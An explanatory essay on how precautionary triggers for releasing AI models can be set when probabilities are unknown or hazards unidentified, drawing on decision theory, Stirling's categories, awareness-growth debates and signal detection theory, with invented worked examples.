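# Precautionary triggers for AI development under unknown probabilities and unidentified hazards

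## What a precautionary trigger is and what it can be uncertain about

A precautionary trigger is the part of a rule that sets when protective measures must start, even though nobody has yet proved that harm will follow. The idea comes from the precautionary principle in environmental and health regulation, and AI companies and legislators have since written their own triggers for advanced AI models. Much of the motivation comes from past failures. *Precautionary Principles*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of asbestos. Regulators disregarded the possibility that it caused lung disease because there was no scientific proof. In such cases, the proof often came too late to prevent severe damage.

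A trigger has to work on incomplete evidence. People may have described a hazard without being able to say how probable it is, or there may be hazards that nobody has described. In both cases the decision-maker lacks a number, but a rule that works well when a probability is unknown can be useless against a hazard that nobody has listed. This section describes the parts of a precautionary rule, then uses a little decision theory to explain why.

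### The three parts of a precautionary rule

The philosopher Neil Manson found that the many wordings of the precautionary principle share a single structure, which Turner and Hartzell (2004) describe in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*. A damage condition specifies a foreseeable harmful effect of an activity. A knowledge condition specifies how much we must know about the causal link between the activity and the effect. When both conditions hold, a remedy applies, which may be anything from a ban to funding for research on alternatives.

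Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, calls the harm, the evidence and the measure a "tripod" and lets each vary with the case. One of his sample rules bans an activity if it might lead to irreversible harm. Another requires a substitute for the activity, where feasible, if there is some scientific evidence that the activity will lead to irreversible harm. The harm is the same in both, but the second rule needs more evidence and imposes a milder measure. The harm and the evidence together make up the trigger for the measure.

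The most quoted wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It requires a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, but its knowledge condition is loose. Governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation.

Six years later, 32 scientists, treaty negotiators, scholars and activists met at Wingspread in the United States and agreed on a stronger text, which appears in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). Under this text, any threat of harm to human health or the environment is enough, even if the harm is not serious or irreversible, and precautionary measures "should be taken" even if some of the causal links are not fully established scientifically.

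The two texts differ on cost and on the burden of proof. Principle 15 covers only cost-effective measures. The Wingspread statement has no such condition, though it does call for an examination of all the alternatives, including no action. Principle 15 does not assign the burden of proof, whereas the Wingspread statement places it on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". If a regulator wanted to delay a new AI model, a rule based on Principle 15 would probably require the regulator to show that there was a threat and that the delay was cost-effective, while a rule based on the Wingspread statement would require the developer to show that the model was safe.

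No one could apply either text as a trigger as it stands. Turner and Hartzell point out that a company that takes no precautions still complies with Principle 15, so long as it does not cite scientific uncertainty as its excuse. They also object that the phrase "measures should be taken" in the central sentence of the Wingspread statement does not specify who must take them or who must pay. A working trigger must specify a harm and a standard of evidence, and decision theory offers a way to set that standard.

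### The release decision as a table

Decision theorists break a choice down into acts, states and outcomes. The acts are the decision-maker's options. The states are the ways the world might be that determine how each act turns out. Stefánsson's *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* uses the example of choosing between driving to work and taking the train. The states include how well the trains are running and how heavy the traffic is, and the outcomes include arriving on time and arriving late.

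Suppose a company has trained a new AI model and must decide whether to release it or hold it back. Its staff have identified one hazard, H: the model might give real help to someone planning a biological attack. The table below assigns a value to each outcome, with holding back set at zero. The values are invented, and only their proportions matter.

| | The model gives no real help with a biological attack | The model gives real help (H) |
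|---|---|---|
| Release | +10 | −1,000 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are utilities, that is, measures of how desirable each outcome is. The standard rule for reading such a table is expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* reduces to a slogan: "choose the act with the highest expected utility". To find the expected utility of an act, one multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If p is the probability of H, then

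EU(release) = 10 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p = 10 − 1,010p

EU(hold back) = 0

If the probability of H is 1 in 1,000, releasing the model scores 8.99, which is better than holding it back. If the probability is 2 in 100, releasing it scores −10.2, which is worse. The two options score the same when 10 − 1,010p equals zero, at a probability just under 1 percent. Anyone who accepts the numbers in the table therefore has a precautionary trigger, which is to hold the model back if the probability of H exceeds about 1 percent. The general form is "act if the probability of harm H exceeds x", where the payoffs determine x.

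One reason to accept the rule is that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a handful of conditions behaves as if maximising expected utility. Most of the conditions look harmless, but one, called continuity, matters for catastrophes. It implies that even a terrible outcome is worth risking for a modest prize if its probability is small enough. Many people disagree, and say they would not accept any chance of death for £10. Stefánsson replies that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a £10 note they had dropped, and so accept a very small chance that a car will kill them. Someone who still rejects continuity for biological attacks cannot write −1,000 in the table, or any other finite number, and may have to set x to zero.

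### Taking away the probabilities

The calculation needs a value for p. A roulette player has one, since the chance that the ball lands in any given pocket of a European wheel is 1 in 37. Someone betting on a football match knows less. In Stefánsson's example, the result may depend on whether a hot-headed midfielder gets sent off. The bettor may know that this has happened in 10 percent of the midfielder's games so far, but not whether the midfielder is in a better or worse mood than usual today. The bettor can still list the possible results (a home win, an away win or a draw) and the events that would bring each about.

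In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. Since "uncertainty" in ordinary speech covers both and much else, many decision theorists prefer "ambiguity" for a case in which the possible outcomes are known but no single probability for them is justified. For example, Turner and Hartzell cite the worry that a genetically modified, insect-resistant variety of maize harms monarch butterflies. The possible harm is easy to state, but the probability that growing the maize would cause it is hard to estimate.

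Suppose the company's advisers disagree in the same way, with one group putting the probability of H at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 20. With the bar at about 1 percent, the trigger fires on the second estimate but not the first, and the company can't use expected utility theory to decide until somebody settles on a value for p. The outcomes in the table don't depend on p, though, and some decision rules use only the outcomes. The best known is maximin, which means picking the act whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of a release is −1,000 and the worst outcome of holding back is 0, so under maximin the company would hold back.

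Maximin may be too cautious as a general policy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an option worth 7 or 6, depending on the state, and another worth 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because its worst outcome is better, even if the 15 is 99 percent likely. But the company can apply maximin without a value for p. The company also knows which hazard it is looking for, so it can have specialists test how much the model helps with the steps of a biological attack. The results bear directly on the disputed value of p.

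### Taking away some of the states

Maximin, like every calculation above, needs a table whose columns list the possible states, and nothing guarantees that the list is complete. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, illustrate the problem with a stylised version of an Australian case from the 1920s. A conservationist wants to get rid of the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat it or go on uprooting the plants by hand. Her table has two states: the moth eats the cactus, or it does not. It has no column for the moth ignoring the cactus, eating native plants and becoming a pest itself. She has also overlooked some acts, such as a targeted chemical treatment. In the real case the moth destroyed the cactus, but other introductions of this kind in Australia ended badly.

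Steele and Stefánsson call her predicament limited awareness. By their definition, a person is aware of a possibility if she could take it into account in the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Limited awareness is deliberately broad, covering both the industrialists of an earlier century, who had no concept of a global greenhouse effect, and someone who forgot to think about health when choosing a career. A hazard is therefore unidentified relative to a particular decision-maker, and an outside specialist may know all about a hazard that is missing from the company's table.

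Considerations missing from a table can also favor going ahead. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the people who decided on it could not have considered the effect of burning imported coal on the climate, which Steele and Stefánsson regard as one of the best reasons for the decision. If a table is incomplete, we can't be sure that the choice it supports rests on the considerations that matter, and it may wrongly favor either going ahead or holding back.

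Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty depends on whether anyone can measure a probability, and a probability is always the probability of something, so the distinction doesn't cover hazards nobody has identified. Elsewhere in the book, he described a businessman who could treat losses as a fixed cost if he knew all the alternative possibilities and the probability of each. The terms "risk" and "uncertainty" concern only the second requirement. According to Stefánsson, economists who followed Knight use "uncertainty" when the bettor knows all the relevant states but not their probabilities, and "unawareness" for the more severe case in which some states, outcomes or options are themselves unknown. Barth and Schreft (2025), in *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, similarly separate knowable from unknowable events. They argue that because no policy can prevent the unknowable ones,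 regulators should build a financial system able to withstand them.

The table for the release decision omits unidentified hazards, which is easy to miss because the table looks complete. Either the model gives real help with a biological attack or it does not, and the two probabilities add up to one. The company wrote +10 in the upper left-hand cell because it took "no help with a biological attack" to mean "no harm". If the model is dangerous in a way nobody at the company has thought of, the true state falls in the left-hand column but the payoff is not +10. Reassuring test results make the error worse, because each test that lowers the probability of H moves probability into the left-hand column and raises the expected utility of release towards 10, while the unlisted hazard stays the same. Philosophers disagree about whether the company could fix the table by adding a column headed "something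 else" and giving it a probability.

A trigger of the form "act if the probability of harm H exceeds x" cannot respond to an unidentified hazard. Before it can fire, someone has to describe H, collect evidence about it, turn the evidence into a probability and compare the result with x. Without a description of the hazard, there is nothing to test for and no probability to compare with x. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the probability is missing rather than very small. Even if x were zero, so that the company had to hold the model back for any hazard on its list that had any chance of being real, the rule would never fire because of a hazard that wasn't on the list.

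A trigger written for H might, by luck, also protect the public from a hazard nobody has identified. If it fires and the company withholds the model altogether, the public avoids any other harm the release would have caused. A filter that blocks answers about pathogens would not provide this wider protection. Once somebody notices the new hazard, the company can write a trigger for it in the ordinary way, but by then the model may have been in use for months.

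Reversing the burden of proof makes the rule respond to a lack of evidence for safety. Whether such a rule covers unidentified hazards depends on what the developer has to prove. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, a review of Steel's book, gives a sample knowledge condition: nobody has proved beyond reasonable doubt that the technology does not cause the effect. That condition still refers to "the effect", and so to a harm that someone has already described. The Science and Environmental Health Network states the demand more broadly, as a duty to vouch for the "harmlessness" of an activity. A rule with that condition covers hazards nobody has listed, but no finite set of tests could show that a model is free of them. The rule would therefore hold back every model, which is one basis for the familiar objection that precaution forbids everything.

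## Telling an unknown probability from an unidentified hazard

People often call a risk "unknown" without saying whether they don't know its probability or don't know what the hazard is. In *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) discuss examples of both under the heading "severe uncertainty". They focus on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many tasks, including some they weren't specifically trained for. Developers who know that such a system can write code can easily foresee someone bypassing its safeguards and using it to write malware, but they have no clear way to estimate the probability of this before the system is widely used. Zanotti and colleagues add that nobody can anticipate all the uses or misuses of such a flexible system.

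A company needs to know which kind of gap it faces before it chooses a trigger.

### Four questions to ask about a gap

The table below gives a rough procedure for classifying the uncertainty.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone describe the harm and how the activity would cause it? | The hazard is identified. | The hazard is unidentified. Skip to the last question. |
| Can anyone design a test whose result would change the probability of the harm? | Run the test if it is safe and affordable. | Check whether the description is too vague. |
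| Do experts dispute the probability of the harm, or whether the hazard exists at all? | The decision involves ambiguity. | The company can use expected utility. |
| Has this class of decision produced surprises before? | Assume that the list of hazards is incomplete, whatever the other answers were. | The list may still be incomplete, but there is less reason to think so. |

A usable description of a hazard includes how the activity could lead to the harm. "The model might help someone plan a biological attack" qualifies, but "the model might turn out to be dangerous" doesn't, because it fits any hazard. Many descriptions fall in between. Steele and Stefánsson discuss solar radiation management, a proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. A policymaker can describe one bad outcome, severe smog, and divide it into "severe smog, with natural systems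 otherwise working as they do now" and "severe smog and something else as well". She has allowed for something else but can't say what it is, so she has identified only part of the danger.

One way to check whether a hazard is described clearly enough is to ask what observation would raise or lower the probability of the harm. If nobody can think of one, the description is usually too vague. Occasionally the description is clear but the test is impractical. For example, the only full test of solar radiation management might be to deploy it, which would mean taking the risk in order to measure it. Such a hazard is identified, although its probability may stay unknown for a long time.

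Experts who dispute whether a hazard exists all understand the harm in question and disagree about its probability. Some may think that the genetically modified maize mentioned earlier poses no danger to monarch butterflies, which puts their estimate at or near zero. Experts who have never considered the hazard have no estimate. If a company asks ten specialists to list the dangers of a model and eight of them don't mention a particular one, it shouldn't record those eight as having estimated its probability at zero.

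The question about past surprises applies even if the company has measured the probability of every hazard on its list, because those measurements don't show that the list is complete. A record of past surprises is inductive evidence that some hazards are missing from it.

### Stirling's four categories

Writers on precaution often use a classification by Andy Stirling, a science policy researcher at the University of Sussex. It distinguishes risk from uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance by how much confidence people can have in the probabilities and in their account of the possible outcomes. In *Precaution in the Governance of Technology* (2016), Stirling objects that conventional risk assessment attaches "single aggregated probabilities" to possibilities that it treats as fully characterised. He considers it unscientific to insist on this method where it doesn't fit, because doing so ignores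 the other three conditions.

| | People can characterise the outcomes with confidence | People dispute the outcomes or cannot list them all |
|---|---|---|
| They have confidence in the probabilities | Risk | Ambiguity |
| They lack confidence in the probabilities | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

Decision theorists use "ambiguity" to mean what Stirling calls uncertainty, which can confuse anyone who reads both literatures. For Stirling, ambiguity concerns the outcomes, including how to divide them up, which ones matter and how to compare them. It can arise even when an outcome is certain. For example, everyone may agree that students will use a new model to write their essays and still disagree about whether this is a harm. A decision theorist would treat that as a dispute about the utilities in a decision table, or about how to word its columns.

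Stirling's category of ignorance is close to limited awareness, but limited awareness doesn't require doubt about the probabilities of the listed hazards. A company might have excellent figures for malware and disputed figures for biological attacks, and be unaware of some further danger. One release decision can therefore belong in several of Stirling's categories at once, and the company should apply the four questions separately to each gap in its knowledge.

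### How a list of possibilities grows

Steele and Stefánsson build their formal model of limited awareness from basic propositions, which are statements without "and", "or" or "not". Let X be the set of basic propositions a person is aware of. A possibility assigns "true" or "false" to every proposition in X, and the person discards the possibilities she thinks inconsistent. She then spreads a total probability of 1 over the remaining possibilities, the set W(X).

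Their example is a tenant deciding whether to keep renting her flat or buy one. She is aware of four basic propositions: she rents, she buys, her current flat is available at a higher rent, and it is available at the same or a lower rent. Since she can't both rent and buy, and the rent can't both rise and not rise, W(X) has four members, such as "she rents, and her current flat is available at a higher rent".

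Then it occurs to her that the landlord might sell the flat. W(X) gains two members, one in which she had planned to rent and one in which she had planned to buy. Steele and Stefánsson call this expansion, because there are more possibilities but each still contains two true propositions. Later she hears that interest rates may go up, which matters if she buys. "Buy, at a time when the rent goes up" now splits into a version with higher interest rates and a version with the same or lower rates. This is refinement, because each version contains three true propositions instead of two.

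Ordinary learning changes neither the number of possibilities nor their length. Bayesians, who represent degrees of belief as probabilities, have a standard rule for it called conditionalisation. On learning E, a person replaces her probability for any proposition B with her earlier probability for B given E:

P_new(B) = P(B | E) = P(B and E) / P(E)

This redistributes probability within W(X). The tenant can't use it to account for the sale, because W(X) contained no sale before she thought of one.

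Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, use the model to separate two things a prospective parent may not know. She may be unable to put a precise probability on outcomes she can imagine, such as being exhausted. She may also be unaware of some possible outcomes, such as a kind of tiredness that still lets a person function reasonably well.

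In the release decision, the same discovery can be an expansion or a refinement, depending on how the company worded its states, and this wording affects what happens to the old probabilities. Suppose the company listed "hazard A" (help with a biological attack) and "no harm". Assuming for simplicity that at most one hazard is real, a new hazard B is inconsistent with both states, so adding it is an expansion. If the company had instead written "A" and "not A", B would be one way for "not A" to be true, so adding it would be a refinement. Steele and Stefánsson notice the same thing about the conservationist and her moth.

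### One extra column for everything else

Adding a column headed "something else" might not have solved the company's whole problem. Philosophers call this entry a catch-all. Derbyshire (2026) recounts in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone* that Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick proposed one for risk analysis in 1981. They imagined a critic who says that any risk analysis lists a finite number of scenarios and that he is worried about the ones nobody thought of. They answered by adding a category for all of those, which makes the list exhaustive by definition.

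If the catch-all can have a probability, a separate theory of unidentified hazards seems unnecessary. Suppose the company assigns 2 percent to hazard A, 6 percent to the catch-all and 92 percent to no harm. When someone recognises hazard B, the company moves 5 of the catch-all's 6 points to B, keeps 1 for hazards still unidentified, and leaves the other two figures unchanged. On this view, the catch-all already included B, so a trigger of the form "act if the total probability of harm exceeds x" covered B from the start.

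People also often reason with vague names. In an example from Steele and Stefánsson, someone choosing between cycling and driving to work allows for "some unusual road incident" without asking whether it will be a collision or a flock of swooping magpies. If that is legitimate, allowing for "some unusual hazard" seems legitimate too.

The difficulty becomes clear when the company tries to fill in the new column. Take the earlier case in which the probability of A was 1 in 1,000 and releasing the model scored 8.99. Let q be the probability of the catch-all, which the company takes from the "no harm" column, and let u be the utility of releasing the model if the catch-all is true. With holding back still at 0,

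EU(release) = 8.99 − (10 − u) × q

The company should hold the model back when q exceeds 8.99 / (10 − u). The thresholds for three possible values of u are as follows.

| Utility of release if "something else" is true | Hold back if its probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| −100 | 8.2% |
| −1,000 | 0.89% |
| −10,000 | 0.09% |

The company could arrive at −1,000 for hazard A by picturing a biological attack and comparing it with other outcomes. It has no specific outcome to picture for the catch-all, so it has no obvious reason to prefer one row of this table to another, and the threshold varies by a factor of about 90 across the rows. The true figure might even be positive, since the catch-all also contains benefits nobody has thought of. The same doubt applies to the zero for holding back.

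The company has no better basis for choosing q. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) collects complaints about this from other philosophers before arguing against them. Wesley Salmon wrote of the "utter intractability" of the catch-all's probability. Richard Bradley asked on what basis anyone could choose the figure when we know nothing about the prospects we are unaware of.

The economist G. L. S. Shackle had raised the problem decades earlier. He called the catch-all a "residual hypothesis" and thought it an "insidious fallacy" to suppose that adding one could by itself account for what we don't know. Derbyshire describes one way it fails, which is that analysts tend to give the residual too little probability, a mistake known as catch-all underestimation bias. If the company in the example had reserved only 1 percent for the catch-all and then gave B 5 percent, it would have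 to take the other 4 percentage points from A and from "no harm". If this happens often enough, a serious hazard can end up with a low probability, and policymakers may stop paying attention to it.

Shackle's own solution was to replace probabilities with potential surprise, which measures how surprised someone would be if a hypothesis came true. Degrees of surprise don't have to add up to a fixed total. A person can regard several rival outcomes as entirely unsurprising and add another without making the rest more surprising, so the measure suits a list that keeps growing. But multiplying a degree of surprise by a utility doesn't give an expected utility, so a company that adopted Shackle's measure would need another way to set x.

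Steele and Stefánsson also doubt that "everything else" means anything definite to the person who writes it down. To understand it as whatever her list leaves out, she would need some grasp of the complete set of possibilities, and by assumption she can't articulate part of that set. They do accept a more modest "subjective catch-all", which stands for the possibilities a person suspects she has left out. Someone who doesn't suspect that her list is incomplete has no subjective catch-all.

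### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians can answer that many ordinary probabilities also rest on thin evidence, and people still act on them. Steele and Stefánsson hold that a subjective catch-all differs from other propositions only in how abstract it is. They also show how to detect the value someone places on it. Suppose a policymaker would go ahead with solar radiation management if she were sure that one of the events on her list would happen, but she decides against it. Her decision is consistent if she considers the catch-all probable enough and expects it to be bad enough. Caution about the unknown is then a case of maximising expected utility and needs no special principle.

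That explains her choice after the fact, but it doesn't help a company that has yet to choose. For this, Steele and Stefánsson propose that she defer to a version of herself who is more aware and otherwise the same. She won't know exactly how that person would value the outcome, but she can consider several candidate valuations and take their average, weighted by probability. If v₁, v₂ and so on are the candidates, then under certain conditions

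value now = P(v₁) × v₁ + P(v₂) × v₂ + …

Suppose the company thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its better-informed future self would value the catch-all outcome of a release at −2,000, a 50 percent chance of 0 and a 40 percent chance of +10. The average is −196, so the company should hold the model back if the probability of the catch-all is above about 4.4 percent.

The formula organizes the reasoning, but the inputs in this example are again invented. It applies only if the decision-maker is sure that her awareness will grow, expects nothing else about herself to change, expects to keep the same probabilities for the states, and doesn't mind which values she ends up with. Steele and Stefánsson admit that the principle behind it may rarely apply. The best source of realistic inputs would probably be a record of how similar decisions turned out, such as counts of past incidents of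 new types.

The reply shows that a catch-all can appear in an expected utility calculation without contradiction, but it doesn't make an unidentified hazard behave like an identified one. The company in the earlier example assigned 2 percent to A, 6 percent to the catch-all and 92 percent to no harm. If its tests rule out A completely and give no evidence about anything else, conditionalisation divides the 2 points between the other two states in proportion to their probabilities. No harm rises to 93.9 percent and the catch-all to 6.1 percent. If the company went on to rule out every hazard on its list, each success would raise the catch-all's probability a little further.

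A company can therefore resolve doubt about an identified hazard by investigating it, and the trigger can depend on what the investigation finds. Only evidence about how good the company is at listing hazards can change its doubt about the catch-all. So even someone who accepts catch-alls has reason to write two triggers, because different evidence should set each one off.

### What happens to the old probabilities

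Many companies will have no catch-all in their table when somebody recognises a new hazard. Their old probabilities already add up to 100 percent, and they have to make room. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this in 2013 and named it reverse Bayesianism. When a person becomes aware of a new possibility, the old ones should keep their ratios to each other. In Steele and Stefánsson's general statement of the rule, if A and C are inconsistent basic propositions that both had positive probability, then

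P(A) / P(C) = P₊(A) / P₊(C)

where P is the probability before the growth in awareness and P₊ the probability after it.

Suppose the company had assigned 2 percent to hazard A and 98 percent to no harm, and it now recognises hazard B and assigns it 5 percent. Hazard A and no harm then share the remaining 95 percent in the same 2-to-98 ratio as before.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard A | 2% | 0.95 × 2% = 1.9% |
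| Hazard B | not on the list | 5% |
| No harm | 98% | 0.95 × 98% = 93.1% |

The outcome "no harm" is 49 times as probable as A both before and after the change. The rule doesn't determine the 5 percent, so the company has to find that figure some other way.

The rule is attractive because it is conservative. Under conditionalisation, a person changes only what the evidence gives them reason to change, and defenders of reverse Bayesianism want the same restraint when awareness grows. Bradley, who accepts a version of the rule, gives the example of someone who thinks cold rain is four times as likely as cold snow. If it then occurs to her that the weather might be misty, she seems to have no reason to change that ratio.

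Even in simple cases, the rule can produce an odd result if a company checks its hazards one at a time. Suppose A has a probability of 1.02 percent, just above the release decision's bar of 0.99 percent, so the trigger has fired. Someone then recognises B and gives it a probability of 5 percent. Reverse Bayesianism reduces A to 0.97 percent, which is below the bar, so a company that looked only at A would lift the restriction just after learning of a second, more probable hazard. The mistake is to keep the old bar, which was calculated on the assumption that the model was safe if A was false. The company has to recalculate the whole table when it adds a hazard.

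### Cases where the ratios should change

Reverse Bayesianism fails whenever the new possibility is relevant to the comparison between the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson describe someone deciding whether to see a film at a cinema that shows only foreign-language films. She has considered whether it will be in French or German, and whether it will be a thriller or a comedy. Then she realises she should also consider how difficult the language will be. This is a refinement, since every possibility on her list splits into an easy version and a hard one. She knows the cinema's owner is simple-minded and would choose a film with easy language, and she associates easy language with thrillers. A thriller now seems more likely relative to a comedy than it did before, and she doesn't appear to have made a mistake.

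The rule's defenders might say that she first becomes aware of the new category, which keeps the ratios the same, and then separately learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing happens in the second step, because she received no new evidence about the film. The evidence she already had became relevant once she thought of the new category. Something similar could happen to a company that had never considered whether users could connect its model to laboratory equipment. If it already knew that most of them could, its estimate for hazard A might rise sharply without anyone running a test.

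*Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (Mahtani, 2021) raises a different problem, which applies directly to the table of hazards. Suppose someone is about to toss a fair ten pence coin. You believe the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads, tails and "it lands lion up" a probability of 50 percent each. You then learn that some ten pence coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. If the ratios of heads to tails and heads to lion stay the same, tails and lion must both stay at 50 percent. The rule therefore gives "it lands Stonehenge up" a probability of zero, even though you now know it could happen.

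Keeping only the ratio of heads to lion doesn't repair the rule. If Stonehenge gets 10 percent, heads and lion get 45 percent each, so tails (lion or Stonehenge) gets 55 percent on a coin you know to be fair. The sensible answer is surely 50 percent for heads, 40 for lion and 10 for Stonehenge.

Mahtani compares this with a case that has the same formal structure. You are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord. You hear someone singing in the shower and think it equally likely to be either of them. Then you realize there may be another tenant. You would naturally take some probability from both Bob and the landlord, which makes it more likely than before that the singer is a tenant. A proportional reduction is therefore right for the singer but wrong for the coin, and Mahtani concludes that no refinement of reverse Bayesianism will get both cases right.

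The company faces the same choice with hazard B. If it keeps the ratio of A to "no harm", it gets the 1.9, 5 and 93.1 percent in the table. If it keeps the ratio of A to "not A", A stays at 2 percent and B's 5 percent comes entirely out of the share previously given to no harm, leaving 93 percent. The company can't tell from the old table which ratio to keep, because "no harm" and "not A" seemed the same before anyone thought of B.

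Mahtani's two cases suggest looking at where the 2 percent came from. If the company got it from direct tests of whether the model helps with biological attacks, discovering B gives it no reason to lower the figure, just as the engraving on the back gives you no reason to doubt that a coin is fair. But if the company was trying to explain a strange test result and had thought only of A and a harmless fault, B is a rival explanation to both, like the other tenant, and the proportional reduction is reasonable. The gap between 2 and 1.9 percent is tiny, but if the company gave B a probability of 50 percent, A would fall to 1 percent under one reading and stay at 2 percent under the other.

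Philosophers haven't agreed on a replacement for reverse Bayesianism. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, argues from Mahtani's cases that we need an account of how a person's set of possibilities changes before we can say how her probabilities should change. Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, says that epistemologists have a well-developed account of learning from new evidence but no satisfactory account of becoming aware of new possibilities.

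de Canson thinks that orthodox Bayesianism already has the resources to describe what happens. She distinguishes three ways in which awareness might seem to grow, using the example of someone who has received a wrapped book and has considered only that it might be a novel or a collection of poems. It may occur to her that the book could be a paperback or a hardback, which divides both of the old possibilities. She may realise that poems can be in verse or in prose, which divides one of them. Or she may learn that there are such things as short stories, which looks like an addition from outside.

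Most philosophers in this debate treat the short stories as a reason to abandon part of the orthodox theory, because the theory could accommodate them only with a catch-all. De Canson argues that using a catch-all is acceptable. On her refinement view, the complete space of possibilities never changes, and short stories were always in the part that was neither novels nor poems. When a person's awareness grows, they can distinguish possibilities they had previously treated as one.

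This fits a company that has left room for the unknown, and it removes the need for a special rule about making space. It fits less well with a company that believed its list was complete. Steele and Stefánsson would say that this company's reasoning had no catch-all, so a description of that reasoning should leave the catch-all column out of the table, even if a wiser observer would add one. A trigger for unidentified hazards would do the most good at such a company, but the company's own probabilities would never set it off.

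## Setting an evidence threshold for an identified hazard

A company can test for an identified hazard, but the tests will sometimes be wrong. If specialists score AI models on how much they help with the steps of a biological attack, some harmless models will get high scores and some harmful ones will get low scores. The company has to choose a cutoff score above which the precautionary trigger fires. Lowering the cutoff reduces misses but increases false alarms.

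*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) calculates the best cutoff with signal detection theory, a statistical method for making yes-or-no decisions from noisy measurements. Kaivanto wants to reconcile precaution with the "innovation principle", under which regulators must also count what society loses when they block a technology. The calculation puts this loss on the same scale as the harm from the hazard.

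### Costs, prior probability and the power to discriminate

A test followed by a decision has four possible outcomes.

| | The model is harmful | The model is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger fires | Correct alarm | False alarm |
| The trigger does not fire | Miss | Correct release |

The formula uses only two differences between the losses assigned to the outcomes. The extra loss from a false alarm is the loss from a false alarm minus the loss from a correct release. The extra loss from a miss is the loss from a miss minus the loss from a correct alarm. In the earlier release decision, the extra loss is 10 for a false alarm and 1,000 for a miss, so the extra loss from a miss is 100 times as large.

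The company also needs a prior probability, meaning the probability that the model is harmful before anyone looks at the test result. Suppose it is 5 percent.

The last input is how well the test separates harmful models from harmless ones. Kaivanto assumes that the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, and measures the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations:

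d′ = (average score of harmful models − average score of harmless models) / standard deviation

If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the test is no better than tossing a coin. A randomly chosen harmful model will score higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 56 percent of the time if d′ is 0.2, 76 percent if d′ is 1, and 92 percent if d′ is 2.

### Finding the cutoff

Suppose a model gets the score x. The company should fire the trigger if the expected cost of a miss, given that score, is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm. This is true when

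(probability of x if harmful) / (probability of x if harmless) > [P(harmless) / P(harmful)] × [extra cost of a false alarm / extra cost of a miss]

The left-hand side is called the likelihood ratio. If the harmless scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, it equals exp(d′x − d′²/2). Setting the two sides equal, taking logarithms and solving for x gives the cutoff:

x* = (1/d′) × [ln(extra cost of a false alarm) − ln(extra cost of a miss) + ln(P(harmless)/P(harmful)) + d′²/2]

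This is the earlier rule in a different form. The cutoff x* is the score at which the probability of harm, updated on the test result, equals the bar of about 1 percent.

In the example, the right-hand side of the inequality is 19 × 1/100, or 0.19. The table shows the best cutoff for three tests. The last column gives the weighted total of errors if the company tests 1,000 models, 50 of which are harmful. Each false alarm counts as 1 and each miss as 100.

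| d′ | Cutoff x* | Harmless models that set off the trigger | Harmful models that set off the trigger | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 43% | 97% | about 580 |
| 1 | −1.16 | 88% | 98% | about 910 |
| 0.2 | −8.2 | all | all | 950 |

A fairly good test (d′ = 2) lowers the company's costs even though it stops 43 percent of harmless models. Releasing all 1,000 models would cost 5,000, and holding them all back would cost 950. The test saves almost 40 percent of that 950, whereas a test at d′ = 1 saves only about 4 percent.

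When d′ is 0.2, the company should ignore the test. The prior of 5 percent is already above the 1 percent bar, so the company needs evidence to release the model but not to hold it back. A score can justify release only if it is at least 5.3 times (1 divided by 0.19) as likely to come from a harmless model as from a harmful one. Because the two curves overlap almost completely, such a score would have to be more than eight standard deviations below average, which in practice never happens.

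### Red, amber and green zones

Kaivanto plots the share of harmless models that set off the trigger against the share of harmful models that do. As the cutoff score falls from very high to very low, each test traces a curve from (0, 0), where the trigger never fires, to (1, 1), where it always does. Statisticians call this a receiver operating characteristic curve. The losses from each kind of error and the prior determine which point on the curve is best.

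If the best point is almost at (1, 1), the case is red, and the regulator should impose the measure without waiting for better evidence. If it is almost at (0, 0), the case is green, and the activity can go ahead although nobody has proved it safe. Cases in between are amber. The regulator chooses the tolerance for "almost", which is a distance of 0.004 in his figures.

With the example's costs and prior, a case is red if d′ is below about 0.56, so the test at d′ = 0.2 puts it in the red zone and the other two leave it in amber. Better tests make the red and green zones harder to reach. At d′ = 2, the case would be red only if a miss cost at least about 28,000 times as much as a false alarm, and green only if a false alarm cost at least about 78 times as much as a miss.

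Kaivanto describes amber as "wait-and-monitor", which is a little misleading. The case is amber at d′ = 1, but the trigger should still fire for nearly nine in ten harmless models. Amber means that the test result can change the decision, so the company should look at the result before deciding. Until then, it should hold the model back, because the 5 percent prior alone is enough to justify doing so.

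Like the earlier threshold, the cutoff requires costs to be finite. Kaivanto therefore restricts his argument to weak forms of precaution such as Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which he reads as allowing trade-offs.

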